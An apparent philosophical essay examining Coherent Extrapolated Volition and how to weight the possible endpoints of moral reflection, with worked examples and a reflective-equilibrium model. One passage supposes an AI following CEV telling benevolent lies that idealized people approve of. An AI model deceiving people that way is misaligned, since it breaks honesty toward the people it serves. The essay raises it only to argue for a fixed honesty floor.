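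One commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is similarly relaxed, suggesting there are probably infinitely many stable utopias that people would willingly choose and be content with, and comparing them to a utopia that humans might design for dogs. Another commenter warns against equating what people would not complain about afterward with what they would willingly choose. The warning matters for any good-enough standard, because a reflection process that changed people's values enough could make them content with almost anything.

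### Why Yudkowsky demoted his own rules

Yudkowsky revised the status of the coherence rules within the same paper, two days after first writing it. He decided he had confused two purposes. CEV might well need rules that require broad agreement if it were a world for people to live in, but a high bar can be a trap in a starting procedure, which is meant to find out what people want next.

But if the bar is so high that every large change requires near-unanimity, people may be unable to correct a poor initial design by the programmers, even when most of them would want to on reflection. Yudkowsky therefore thought that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, without a political compromise. He would accept compromise in writing rules, but not in writing the rules for making rules, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove by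 compromising.

Yudkowsky now regarded the rules about coherence and influence as optional additions. The starting design might still include them, provided they didn't make it too hard to move to something better. He left the original passages in to show that he was still working on these issues, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

The thresholds are therefore best read as a first attempt at the right kind of caution. The rule against guessing is firmer, because Yudkowsky repeats it in the paper's questions and answers as a general principle of AI design: an AI must not force an answer out of a procedure it has found inadequate.

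### Later versions of the proposal

A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the restriction to what most existing people would predictably want. If nearly everyone, after extrapolation, wanted not to be turned into paperclips but disagreed about the best pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The article also reserves CEV for a later stage and recommends a limited task for a project's first very advanced AI, because CEV is too hard to get right on a first try.

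The two versions treat a complete failure to find coherence differently. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted "humanity doesn't want anything coherent" as a possible answer, though he allowed some searching for a better definition first. In the Arbital version, incoherence everywhere is a sign that someone has chosen a silly definition of volition. The argument is that there must be some way to help a large group of people, even if only by giving the hungry ones a pizza they like. This is persuasive for food and paperclips, where nearly everyone already agrees, but less so for the long-term questions on which Mara's endpoints differ.

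*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a page on the web forum LessWrong, quotes a comment by Yudkowsky on the several-endpoints problem. He explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated volition, not that the volition is bound to be coherent. Where reflection has multiple attractors, his term for places where it tends to settle, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself."

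Another Arbital example applies this to a single person with circular preferences. She prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could work out what she would ask for after learning about the inconsistency. If her answer varies wildly with the wording of the explanation, it depends on the path of reflection, so one should stop relying on extrapolation and fall back on something simpler, such as letting her choose her own toppings and making sure that the pizza isn't poisoned.

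The later version also keeps the protection for minorities with strong preferences. Most of humanity would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed this should be able to prevent it. The suggested mechanism is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates can concentrate their limited influence on the decisions they care about most.

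In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this model from Thomas Cederborg. Bostrom's original version starts from a *random-dictator baseline*: if the delegates fail to agree, each has an equal chance of getting complete control. Suppose that 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the other 99% and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth

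0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand control of all resources in return for not causing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason to reject the baseline.

### Extrapolating first or cohering first

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argued that the proposal's two parts, coherence and extrapolation, conflict. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may behave much alike in everyday life. Their ideologies predict little about whether they are polite or kind, but more about how they vote and give to charity. If they had complete power to redesign the universe, their plans would differ enormously, and one might consider another's paradise a hell. Asking what people would want if they were the people they wish they were encourages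 this kind of distant, idealistic thinking. He wrote, "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." He proposed constructing humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolating it afterward.

Yudkowsky had predicted the opposite a decade earlier. He argued that many disagreements come from different guesses about facts or from poor reasoning, which more knowledge and thought would correct. Others come from impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were. He added that the hatreds of opposing groups cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi or Martin Luther King, add up. Neither he nor Armstrong offers data, and both may be partly right. More reflection could settle disputes over means while sharpening those over ultimate ends.

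One reply to Armstrong is that the AI would model a believer who expects the same events as the AI does, not one who hears that God doesn't exist and screams back. It wouldn't try to talk people out of their ideologies. People would then judge concrete situations they might live in, so most of the idealistic thinking would disappear. When Armstrong asked whether this had always been the plan, the respondent admitted to not having formulated the issue explicitly at the time, and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

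Another reply is that people could converge by compromising on shared goals, and that extrapolation should make agreement easier because cooperation has increased through history. A skeptic in the same discussion answered that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. That seems fair unless the algorithm includes bargaining, in which case the result would depend on the bargaining rules.

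Another argument against cohering first is that social pressure can make people act alike in daily life without giving them the same values. A coherent volition built from their present agreement might then capture little beyond good manners.

The order in which the AI extrapolates and looks for agreement could change the result. Suppose three people agree today that lying is wrong, but only one of them thinks that animals matter. If the AI looks for agreement first, it keeps the rule about lying and drops the concern for animals before anyone has reflected on it. If it extrapolates first, all three might come to care about animals, creating an agreement that the AI would otherwise have missed. Or one of them might decide that kind lies are fine, ending their agreement about lying.

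This is a serious drawback of Armstrong's order, because moral reforms often begin as minority views. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to go far enough to reveal which of today's normal practices people will later see as crimes. He notes that even most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A volition built from what Americans agreed on in 1800 could have included that prejudice in its starting point.

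He also treats the order as adjustable. He would not object to a starting design that extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without running into long-distance vetoes. If that failed, the design could try one other order of evaluation, which he doesn't specify, and would stop if that failed too. The search must be small and look only for coherence. A person he calls the Last Judge would look at the outcome and could only approve or reject it.

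Searching even a few stopping points for one where people agree weakens the evidence that agreement provides. In Mara's case, stopping after one argument instead of two could change which endpoint had the most weight, so an AI that picks its stopping point this way may find agreement that depends on when it stopped. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger. Elsewhere in the paper, he would allow programmers who dislike a result about three tries at a different design, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Agreement across a wide range of stopping points would be much better evidence than agreement at a single one.

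### Harmful majorities and fixed limits

A high bar for coherence gives minorities some protection, but a large and determined majority could still clear it. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to forbid it in the starting design, because programmers who adjust CEV until it gives the right answer might as well abandon it. The programmers could still decline to run CEV, or leave that decision to the Last Judge.

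The Arbital version adds a more elaborate check, in which the AI extrapolates everyone's volition and then lets the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors vote yes or no on the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone's volition again, but leaves out any part of people's decision-making that would ignore the welfare of others if it had unchecked power. A second rejection shuts the AI down safely. Since the contributors can only accept or reject each result, a "no" is more powerful than a "yes" here too.

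It also gives the contributors a special position, and a commenter on the Arbital page questions even the equal weighting of everyone else. The commenter doubts that there is an obvious choice between counting each living person equally, weighting people by their present influence, and including everyone who has ever lived. "Eighty percent agree" has no definite meaning until someone decides whom to count and how much weight to give each person.

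How much protection people need depends partly on what individual volitions are like. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) defends the claim in its title while accepting that Putin has done some terrible things. *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* takes the opposite side, and a participant in that discussion guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure. That guess happens to match the share in Cederborg's objection, where 1% was enough to ruin a lottery for everyone else.

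Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Its standard of correctness is still what people would want, so the standard is useless until the whole extrapolation problem is solved. They propose a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that would hold even against extrapolated wishes. For example, an AI following CEV would tell some benevolent lies if it concluded that idealized people would approve of them, but the floor would forbid those lies however many people approved.

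Kazeev and Phan also argue that CEV already includes part of this floor, because people can't know more and think faster without accuracy and competence. These two have the practical advantage that we can check them against the world today, whereas nobody can check an extrapolated volition. The case for making honesty and lawfulness absolute is weaker, since Kazeev and Phan themselves say that reflection would tend to support them but isn't guaranteed to.

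In 2004 Yudkowsky considered including fixed rights but left them out because he feared choosing badly. He thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the AI's successor would include a bill of rights, but he wanted humanity's extrapolated volition to write it. Kazeev and Phan would instead publish successive versions of the floor and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge them. Errors could then be corrected, but the corrections would depend on arguments among people as they are now, whose judgment CEV was supposed to improve on.

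## Tomasik's count of attractors and the authority of likely endpoints

Yudkowsky was content to choose randomly among several good endpoints. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, proposes first applying many methods of extrapolation to many initial conditions to see whether some attractors, or stable endpoints, are more common than others. The results might rule out many moral views as unstable, and one could then perhaps weight the rest.

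Tomasik gives no formula, but his count could take this form:

w(e) = Σ ν(m) × λ(k) × P(e | m, k), summed over all starting minds m and methods k

Here ν(m) is the share of runs that start from mind m, λ(k) is the share that use method k, and P(e | m, k) is the chance that such a run ends at e. A good enough simulation could estimate P(e | m, k), but whoever sets up the count has to choose ν and λ.

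### Which minds and which methods

Tomasik illustrates this dependence with two starting populations. If the runs started with arbitrary minds, about as many might end up wanting more suffering as wanting less. If they started with minds in proportion to how often evolution produces them, most would end up wanting less, because he expects many societies to share a norm of reducing suffering.

Suppose that "kind" minds end up as suffering reducers 95% of the time and as suffering increasers 5% of the time, and that "cruel" minds do the reverse. An even mix of the two gives each endpoint a weight of 0.5. If 90% of the starting minds are kind and the process of reflection stays the same, suffering reduction gets a weight of (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.86.

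Evolution favors norms that help the people who hold them survive and have children. This affects any count that starts from the evolved population, which may seem the natural choice because nobody has met an arbitrary mind. Tomasik points out that ideologies demanding celibacy of all their followers, like that of the Shakers, are unlikely to last. The count would therefore give celibate moralities little weight for a reason unrelated to their merits. The reassuring result about suffering has the same kind of explanation.

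It is also unclear who belongs in the population. Tomasik asks why an extrapolation should include only the humans now on Earth and leave out our ancestors on the savanna, aliens, or whatever intelligent species might have evolved if the dinosaurs had survived. He objects, too, that a process built on argument and discussion excludes most nonhuman animals, although they have emotions and implicit desires.

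Restricting the count to one person reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tomasik mentions tiredness, company and yesterday's movie among the trivial things that affect people's moral outlook, so even Mara has many possible starting states. One could also simulate the lives she might have led since childhood. Starting the count when Mara is thirty will favor views she has already formed, while starting it when she is five will give more weight to views she might have formed instead.

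The choice of methods matters at least as much. Tomasik notes that for any moral view X, one possible idealization procedure is "update to view X". If the count includes every such procedure, every view is the endpoint of some run, and its weight depends on the share of runs using the procedure that installs it. One then cannot discard any view as unstable, because each is stable under its own procedure. So before counting, someone must again decide which steps to allow, and Tomasik leaves open cases such as psychedelic mushrooms and poignant music.

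Once that decision is made, ruling views out is more reliable than ranking those that remain. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* approvingly quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that the remotely plausible versions of himself after reflection may differ greatly, but none would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. If nearly every combination of starting mind and method rejects a view, its weight will be small under almost any choice of shares. The ranking of two common endpoints depends much more on that choice.

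### Why Tomasik expects many endpoints

Tomasik compares moral intuitions to a leaf blowing along a sidewalk, and doubts that it makes sense to ask which way the leaf really wants to go. He also compares them to a piece in the board game Chutes and Ladders, which moves with the dice and sometimes jumps up or down the board. A person may eventually reach an endpoint, which Tomasik calls an absorbing state, but he thinks there are many. He expects studying philosophy to lead to different endpoints than studying biology or international relations, because each field changes the brain differently.

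Early experiences may have an outsized effect because the brain becomes less flexible with age. The usual analogy is sledding on fresh snow, where later runs tend to follow the tracks carved by the first. In Tomasik's informal experience, it is almost impossible to change the moral views of anyone over about 25, and the core of his own view was in place by 19. He allows for exceptions, such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who switched to a different form of utilitarianism late in his career. Tomasik thinks more learning and discussion are unlikely to bring humanity to a shared moral view if people acquire moral views more like sexual tastes than like mathematical knowledge.

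The evidence for this is thin. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that people's early circumstances shape their core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. That fits Tomasik's picture, but it concerns whole populations and economic conditions, not how individuals respond to arguments. The experiment in which a class on the ethics of meat changed students' opinions can't show whether people twice their age would have changed their minds as much.

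Tomasik also sketches a mechanism that could produce several endpoints. He pictures moral thinking as a network of ideas, each with a positive or negative value and with connections of varying strength to other ideas. To judge an act, one multiplies the value of each related idea by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. Suppose that "harming animals" has a value of −10 for Mara and a connection of strength 2 to eating meat, while "dinner with my family" has a value of 8 and a connection of strength 1. Eating meat then scores

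(−10 × 2) + (8 × 1) = −12

Mara can accept this and stop, or she can persuade herself that farm animals hardly notice how they live, which might cut the first connection to 0.5 and raise the score to −5 + 8 = 3. Either response makes her behavior agree with her judgment again. Tomasik gives a similar example of a meat eater who resolves the conflict by adjusting the network, though he says he is unsure how the model should work in detail. Acting on the new judgment may strengthen it. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak.

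A commenter on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* uses acquired tastes as an everyday example. Beer tastes terrible to most people at first. Those who keep drinking it may come to enjoy it and be glad they persisted, while those who never start don't miss it. The commenter concludes that both outcomes are stable and that a person's history determines which one they reach.

Another commenter replies that such differences matter in practice but arise only because people stop before they reach coherence. Someone who interprets a later argument in light of an earlier one should go back and reinterpret the earlier one too. The reply appeals to Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis h. After hearing A and B, that probability is proportional to

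P(h) × P(A and B | h)

and the second factor is the same whichever came first. This is a good argument where a value rests on a belief that evidence can correct. The commenter thinks that even apparently brute tastes have such beliefs underneath them, and expects a person who learned enough about heroin to stop wanting it. But Bayes' rule removes only the effect of order, so people who start with different values of P(h) can still disagree after hearing the same finite evidence. It is also unclear what evidence would tell Mara how to trade off present pain against humanity's survival if she cares about both for their own sake. Carlsmith makes the general point that if incomplete knowledge of the world can't settle such conflicts, complete knowledge may not settle them either.

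### What a high weight reflects

A forecast of where someone's reflection would lead partly describes that person. If Mara would reach X after most sequences of books and conversations, then something in her present character makes her respond strongly to pain. X would seem to express that character better than an endpoint she could reach only through a very unlikely series of encounters. Her character is itself a product of luck, but that need not count against this. Tomasik argues that the arbitrariness of our genes and history isn't necessarily a bias to eliminate, because without any genes or experiences there would be no "you" at all.

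In Mara's case we can roughly separate her own contribution from that of her surroundings. If she hears both arguments, X, Y and Z get weights of at least 0.35, 0.1 and 0.1, whichever argument she hears first. These add up to 0.55, and how the remaining 0.45 is divided depends on the order. All of it goes to X if she always hears A first. If the two orders are equally likely, X has a weight of 0.575, of which Mara's responses guarantee 0.35 and the other 0.225 depends on the order.

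This supports a modest claim for likely endpoints. An endpoint that remains likely under many different orders, wordings and surroundings is probably likely because of the person reflecting, though whoever made the arrangement may be the reason if the endpoint is likely under only one.

### Seductive arguments and skewed surroundings

A person's stable responses can also lead them astray. Lukas Gloor, who wrote *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, warns of arguments that persuade by exploiting features of the human mind. He imagines a candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like becoming convinced of a morality centered on candy, but an observer would suspect that something had gone wrong.

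A trap of this kind gains weight as reflection gets longer. Suppose that Mara has a 1% chance of trying the candy in each year of reflection, and that once she tries it she never wants anything else. The chance that it has captured her after n years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% after a century and more than 99% after five centuries. Her other values would then not strictly be endpoints at all, because enough further reflection would eventually dislodge them. Carlsmith considers the extreme possibility that some such idea takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. That endpoint would have a weight of one, and Tomasik's count would show perfect agreement.

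The surroundings can skew the result even without a seductive argument. Gloor describes reflecting in a comfortable retreat while the outside world is paused, with no factory farms to shut down and nobody to lift out of poverty. He thinks a person there would be more likely to take on the mission of making a future utopia go well than the mission of dealing with present injustices, and he leaves open whether this is good or bad. For Mara, such a retreat would probably raise the weight of Y and lower that of X, even though it was meant only to give her time to think.

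Improbable endpoints may be better than common ones. Gloor mentions the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who by the late eighteenth century was arguing for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and protection for animals. Very few of his contemporaries reached all three conclusions. Someone surveying the likely results of reflection in his day, based on the books and conversations then available, might well have given his views a tiny weight. Most people now regard at least abolition and equal rights for women as moral progress.

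### Likelihood, credence and legitimacy

An endpoint's weight measures its *likelihood*. This is different from *credence*, which is someone's confidence that the endpoint is right, and from *legitimacy*, which depends on whether the steps leading to it were acceptable ways of changing a person's mind. The candy morality could be very likely even though nobody outside the process believes it or approves of how it spreads. Bentham's views were unlikely but may have been right, and he reached them by ordinary argument.

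The likelihood of reaching an endpoint can be evidence that it is right, but only if reflection tends to find the right answer. Suppose Mara gives X, Y and Z a credence of 1/3 each, then learns that X has the largest endpoint weight. If that result is three times as likely when X is right as when it is wrong, her odds on X rise from 1:2 to 3:2, which is a credence of 0.6. If X would have had the largest weight whether or not it was right, perhaps because pain is so vivid, her credence stays at 1/3. Neither calculation uses X's weight of 0.575. The change in her credence depends on whether X's being right would help explain why reflection tends to end there.

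Judging legitimacy requires a different kind of standard. Kanwal and Tran, who write about how AI systems influence what people come to want, propose that changes in a person's values should remain coherent, be endorsed by the person on reflection, rest on sound knowledge, resist manipulation, and leave the person more capable under uncertainty. They don't treat all deliberate shaping of values as suspect, since moral education does it too. But applying their standard on manipulation still requires a way to tell manipulation from persuasion.

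Carlsmith examines one test, which is to distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. A fiery speaker who could convince you of anything fails it. So does growing up somewhere, because most people would have become attached to a different hometown if they had been born there. Other influences pass the test but still look dubious. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it insight afterwards. Carlsmith doubts there is a neutral fact about which judgment is right.

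Even if everyone agreed on which steps were illegitimate, they would still have to decide how to treat the paths that contain them. Suppose that half the times Mara hears A first and accepts it, she does so only because of a deceptively edited film. Both orders are equally likely, so these paths have 0.2 of the total measure. If we want to know where Mara ends up given that nobody deceives her, we delete those paths and rescale the rest. X then gets 0.375 / 0.8 ≈ 0.47, Y gets 0.34 and Z gets 0.19. If we want to know where she would have ended up had nobody deceived her, we rerun those paths without the film. If she then rejects A, half of the 0.2 goes to Y and half to Z, so X and Y tie at 0.375 and Z gets 0.25.

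### No privileged idealization procedure

These difficulties would be manageable if there were one correct procedure, because we would then have more reason to use its weights than any others. Carlsmith argues that there probably isn't one. He is criticizing *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would have a certain attitude toward it after an idealization procedure.

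He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. We could make the robot smarter and better informed, then read that part of the program to check that its goal was still the same. Human values are a tangle of habits, feelings and beliefs with no such place to read, and idealization has to turn them into a definite set of values. On this view, those values are correct because idealization produces them, so we have nothing independent to check them against.

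The most appealing candidate for a privileged procedure is to give the person full information. That would correct mistakes of fact, but a being with all the information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself recommending a world of intricate machines and light patterns over a world of happy puppies, for reasons he can't understand. He isn't sure the recommendation should count as his own. Full information also doesn't determine how much weight to give a simple theory over a firm intuition. One could borrow the standards that work in science, where we can check the answers, but Carlsmith asks why they should govern a domain with no independent truth to find.

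Gloor reaches a similar conclusion by trying to specify a reflection procedure. He divides it into a reflection environment, which is the set of options a person has, and a reflection strategy, which is how the person uses them. His preferred environment includes a superintelligent adviser and simulations of near-copies of the person. The copies could find out what the person would value after discovering the effective altruism community in San Francisco instead of Oxford, or after reading certain authors in a different order. This is in effect part of Tomasik's count, run on a single person. In Gloor's version, however, the copies write reports, and the person decides what to make of them.

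Setting up such an environment requires many judgments. Years alone could distort a person's values through loneliness, but companions would bring their own influence. Removing competition for status might make reflection more careful, or it might let people adopt extreme values they could never live by. Gloor asks why someone qualified to make all these decisions before reflecting couldn't also form some moral convictions that early.

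He mentions another environment that would make endpoint weights unusually easy to calculate. The adviser writes a fixed tree of yes-or-no questions, and each set of answers assigns the person a type of values, as a personality quiz might. One could calculate the probability of every path from how the person tends to answer. Gloor expects that many people, himself included, would refuse to let such a quiz determine their values, because they would have too little understanding of the outcome and control over it. Knowing the exact probability of each path would not remove this objection.

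### Uncertain values and under-defined values

Different runs of reflection can end differently even when the person is confident at the end of each. Gloor distinguishes two explanations. The person may be *uncertain* about values that are already there to discover, in which case more reflection should reveal them. Or the person's values may be *under-defined*, meaning that even all the facts about the person don't determine a unique set of values. He treats this as a matter of degree.

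The weights should be read differently in the two cases. If Mara is uncertain, one endpoint is what she really values, and a weight of 0.575 on X might help her estimate the chance that it is X. If her values are under-defined, there is no fact about which endpoint she really values, so 0.575 cannot be the probability that it is X. It is how often a certain process would produce X, and measuring that frequency more precisely would not show that she had really valued X all along.

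Gloor compares moral views to mountains in fog. While the fog hides them, a person has good reason to keep reflecting. If it lifts and reveals several mountains, asking which one is correct no longer makes sense, but a person may still be drawn to one of them. Similarly, one athlete may train for marathons and another for sprints without either being wrong about what fitness is. A person drawn to no view in particular could give several views a share of the votes in a moral parliament. Gloor calls this an ad hoc way of coping with indecision, because there is no factual uncertainty for the shares to represent.

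The distinction also determines what Mara risks by deferring to the count. If she is simply uncertain, she can learn much from it. If she is no longer uncertain and is already committed to sparing creatures pain, accepting a mixture that is only 57.5% X would mean giving up part of something she cares about because of how often reflection reaches each endpoint. Gloor cautions, though, that people can mistake the foothills of one huge mountain for several separate hills, so she should be fairly sure of what she sees.

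### Who chooses the percentages?

If no outside standard fixes the weights, perhaps the person whose values are being extrapolated should set them, as a commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* holds. Suppose someone values a feeling of heat in the mouth without realizing that either temperature or spice can cause it. Once they learn this, they might value either, both, or neither. They might even want several extrapolations of themselves, with a percentage assigned to each. The commenter says that the way to find out is to ask the person how they want to be extrapolated, and that the choice isn't ours.

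This settles who has the authority to choose, and it is a fair objection to designers who set the weights by counting paths or by assuming that every order of the arguments is equally likely. If Mara wants X to have 70% of the influence, a simulation that gives it 57.5% doesn't show that she is mistaken. But it's still unclear whether to ask the present Mara or a later one, and hearing A could change her answer. The food example is easy partly because learning the difference between heat and spice doesn't change the person's standards for a good choice, whereas Mara's two arguments may change hers.

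One option is to follow Mara's actual wishes about extrapolation, but Carlsmith sees several problems with this. Her wishes about procedures may conflict, just as her wishes about meat do. It is also unclear why they should overrule her other wishes. If she favors a procedure that demands consistency, and it would eliminate her attachment to family dinners, she could reasonably doubt the procedure for that reason. And if her present wishes settle how she should reflect, she can't be wrong about it, although people do seem to make such mistakes. Another commenter on the Putin post describes someone who hates a man called Bob so intensely that they would arrange their reflection to preserve the hatred.

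The other option is to use Mara's extrapolated wishes about extrapolation. Finding those requires a procedure for extrapolating them, and choosing that procedure depends on further wishes. Tomasik calls this an infinite regress. A similar problem appears in the literature on moral uncertainty. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts higher-level normative uncertainty among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. Stopping after a fixed number of levels seems arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of carefully checked thought, then wonders why not a hundred copies or a billion years.

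One could try to escape by looking for weights that reproduce themselves. Leave Z aside, and suppose that Mara at X would give X 90% of the influence and Y 10%, while Mara at Y would give X 20% and Y 80%. Starting from equal weights, averaging their answers gives X

(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55

Repeating the calculation with the new weights gives X a weight of 0.585, and its weight eventually settles at 2/3. It would settle there from any starting weights, so the regress does no harm in this case. But this result depends on both versions of Mara conceding something. If Mara at Y refused to give X any influence while Mara at X still conceded 10%, repeating the calculation would move all the weight to Y. The method favors whichever version of her concedes less, and a fanatic who conceded nothing would outweigh them both.

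If each version gave all the influence to her own endpoint, every set of weights would reproduce itself and the calculation would give no reason to pick one set over another. That may be the usual case, because each endpoint is stable under further reflection, so Mara would tend to approve of whichever one she had reached. She could also explain away the other endpoint. She might say at X that talk of the distant future had once distracted her from real pain, or at Y that pity had once kept her from seeing what was at stake. Carlsmith points out that even someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment they discovered what matters. We therefore can't decide which endpoint to prefer by asking whether Mara would approve of it once she got there.

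Approval from the earlier person is at least harder to manufacture. In the discussion under *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, one participant suggests trying out each major change, reversing it, and letting the original self decide from the record whether to adopt it. Another points out that a short trial would reveal an obvious disaster but could miss slow drift, in which thousands of reasonable-looking steps end in something monstrous. Longer trials would reveal more drift, but they would also let the present Mara veto changes she might not yet be able to appreciate, such as those that led Bentham away from the opinions of his time.

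Carlsmith suggests treating the possible results of reflection as advisers, whom one may trust to different degrees, instead of looking for a hypothetical self who has the final say. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. By the same reasoning, Mara could learn that X is her most likely endpoint and still decide against it. Gloor adds that deferring is also a decision, because if Mara adopts the weights as they stand, she makes herself into someone who trusts the procedure more than her own moral intuitions.

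## Simulations that count where reflective equilibrium ends

Tomasik's count requires knowing how often reflection from a given starting mind ends at each endpoint. Nobody can simulate Mara well enough to find out, but philosophers in Bern and Karlsruhe have simulated a far simpler artificial agent. It holds views on six to nine sentences and revises them by reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other. With so few sentences, a computer can usually trace every path the revision might take and list every endpoint.

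### Commitments, theory and the function Z

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built the model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* to answer the complaint that reflective equilibrium is only a metaphor. The model starts from a *sentence pool*, a fixed list of sentences about one topic and their negations. Deductively valid arguments link some of the sentences, so accepting one may commit the agent to others. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She can leave sentences undecided and contradict herself indirectly, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool, and the theory's *content* is everything that follows from them.

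Three standards determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account* is high if the theory implies what the agent accepts and little else. *Systematicity* is high if a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* is high if she has kept the commitments she began with. The *achievement function* Z adds them up:

Z = (αA × account) + (αS × systematicity) + (αF × faithfulness)

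The three weights αA, αS and αF sum to one and express how much the agent cares about each standard when the standards conflict. They are not weights on the endpoints of reflection.

Each standard is a score of the form 1 − x², where x measures how far the agent falls short. For account, a sentence adds 1 penalty point if the agent accepts it and the theory contradicts it or doesn't imply it, and 0.3 if the theory implies it but she has no view on it. For faithfulness, each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed adds 1 point, and new commitments add none. In both cases x is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences, not counting negations. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.

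The agent first keeps her commitments and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. Then she keeps that theory and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The resulting state, called a *fixed point*, is the model's version of an endpoint. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always reaches a fixed point, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many states.

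### One adjustment by hand

Andreas Freivogel, who has done most of the later work on the model, illustrates it with four sentences from the literature on trolley cases. They appear here in shortened form:

- *Judge*: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *Push*: a bystander must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save five.
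- *Never kill*: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Never kill implies Judge and Push, and implies that Switch is false. Suppose the agent begins with Judge, Switch and Push, has no view on Never kill, and uses weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Her commitments haven't changed yet, so faithfulness is 1 whichever theory she picks. Three of the candidate theories score as follows.

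| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never kill | 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch and Push | 1 − (0.3/4)² = 0.994 | 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Switch alone | 1 − (2.3/4)² = 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

Never kill contradicts one of her commitments, but it scores best because a single principle covers so much. No other theory does better. She adopts it and turns to her commitments. If she accepts everything the theory implies, she has to reverse her view of Switch, which lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. Z is then

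(0.55 × 1) + (0.35 × 1) + (0.10 × 0.9375) = 0.994

Accepting Never kill while keeping Switch would score only 0.966, so she gives up Switch. After that, neither step changes anything. Freivogel (2023) reports the same fixed point in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*

If 0.15 of the weight moves from systematicity to account, the weights become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Never kill scores 0.926 as her first theory, but the three separate principles score 0.946, so she adopts those instead. Because Switch rules out Never kill, she then adds the negation of Never kill to her commitments and stops, with a Z of 0.95. She starts with the same opinions as before but now ends up approving of diverting the trolley.

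She has also stopped short of a *global optimum*, a state with the highest Z of all those open to her. That state is Never kill with all its consequences, which would still score 0.994 under the new weights. She can't get there because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, and switching only her theory to Never kill would lower Z from 0.95 to 0.825.

Beisbart and colleagues call a global optimum a full reflective equilibrium when the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. They leave open whether a view is justified because it is such a state or because the agent followed the right steps, though their own treatment leans toward the first. Someone computing endpoint weights must choose between these, because a measure over paths gives weight to the states where the process stops. In the second calculation, all the weight goes to a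 state that is worse than another by the agent's own standards.

### Ties

If the agent weights account exactly 2.5 times as heavily as systematicity, Never kill and the three separate principles have the same Z when she chooses her first theory. An agent keeps her current theory if it is among the best, but she doesn't have one yet, so the model picks one of the two at random. One pick leads her to reject Switch and the other to keep it.

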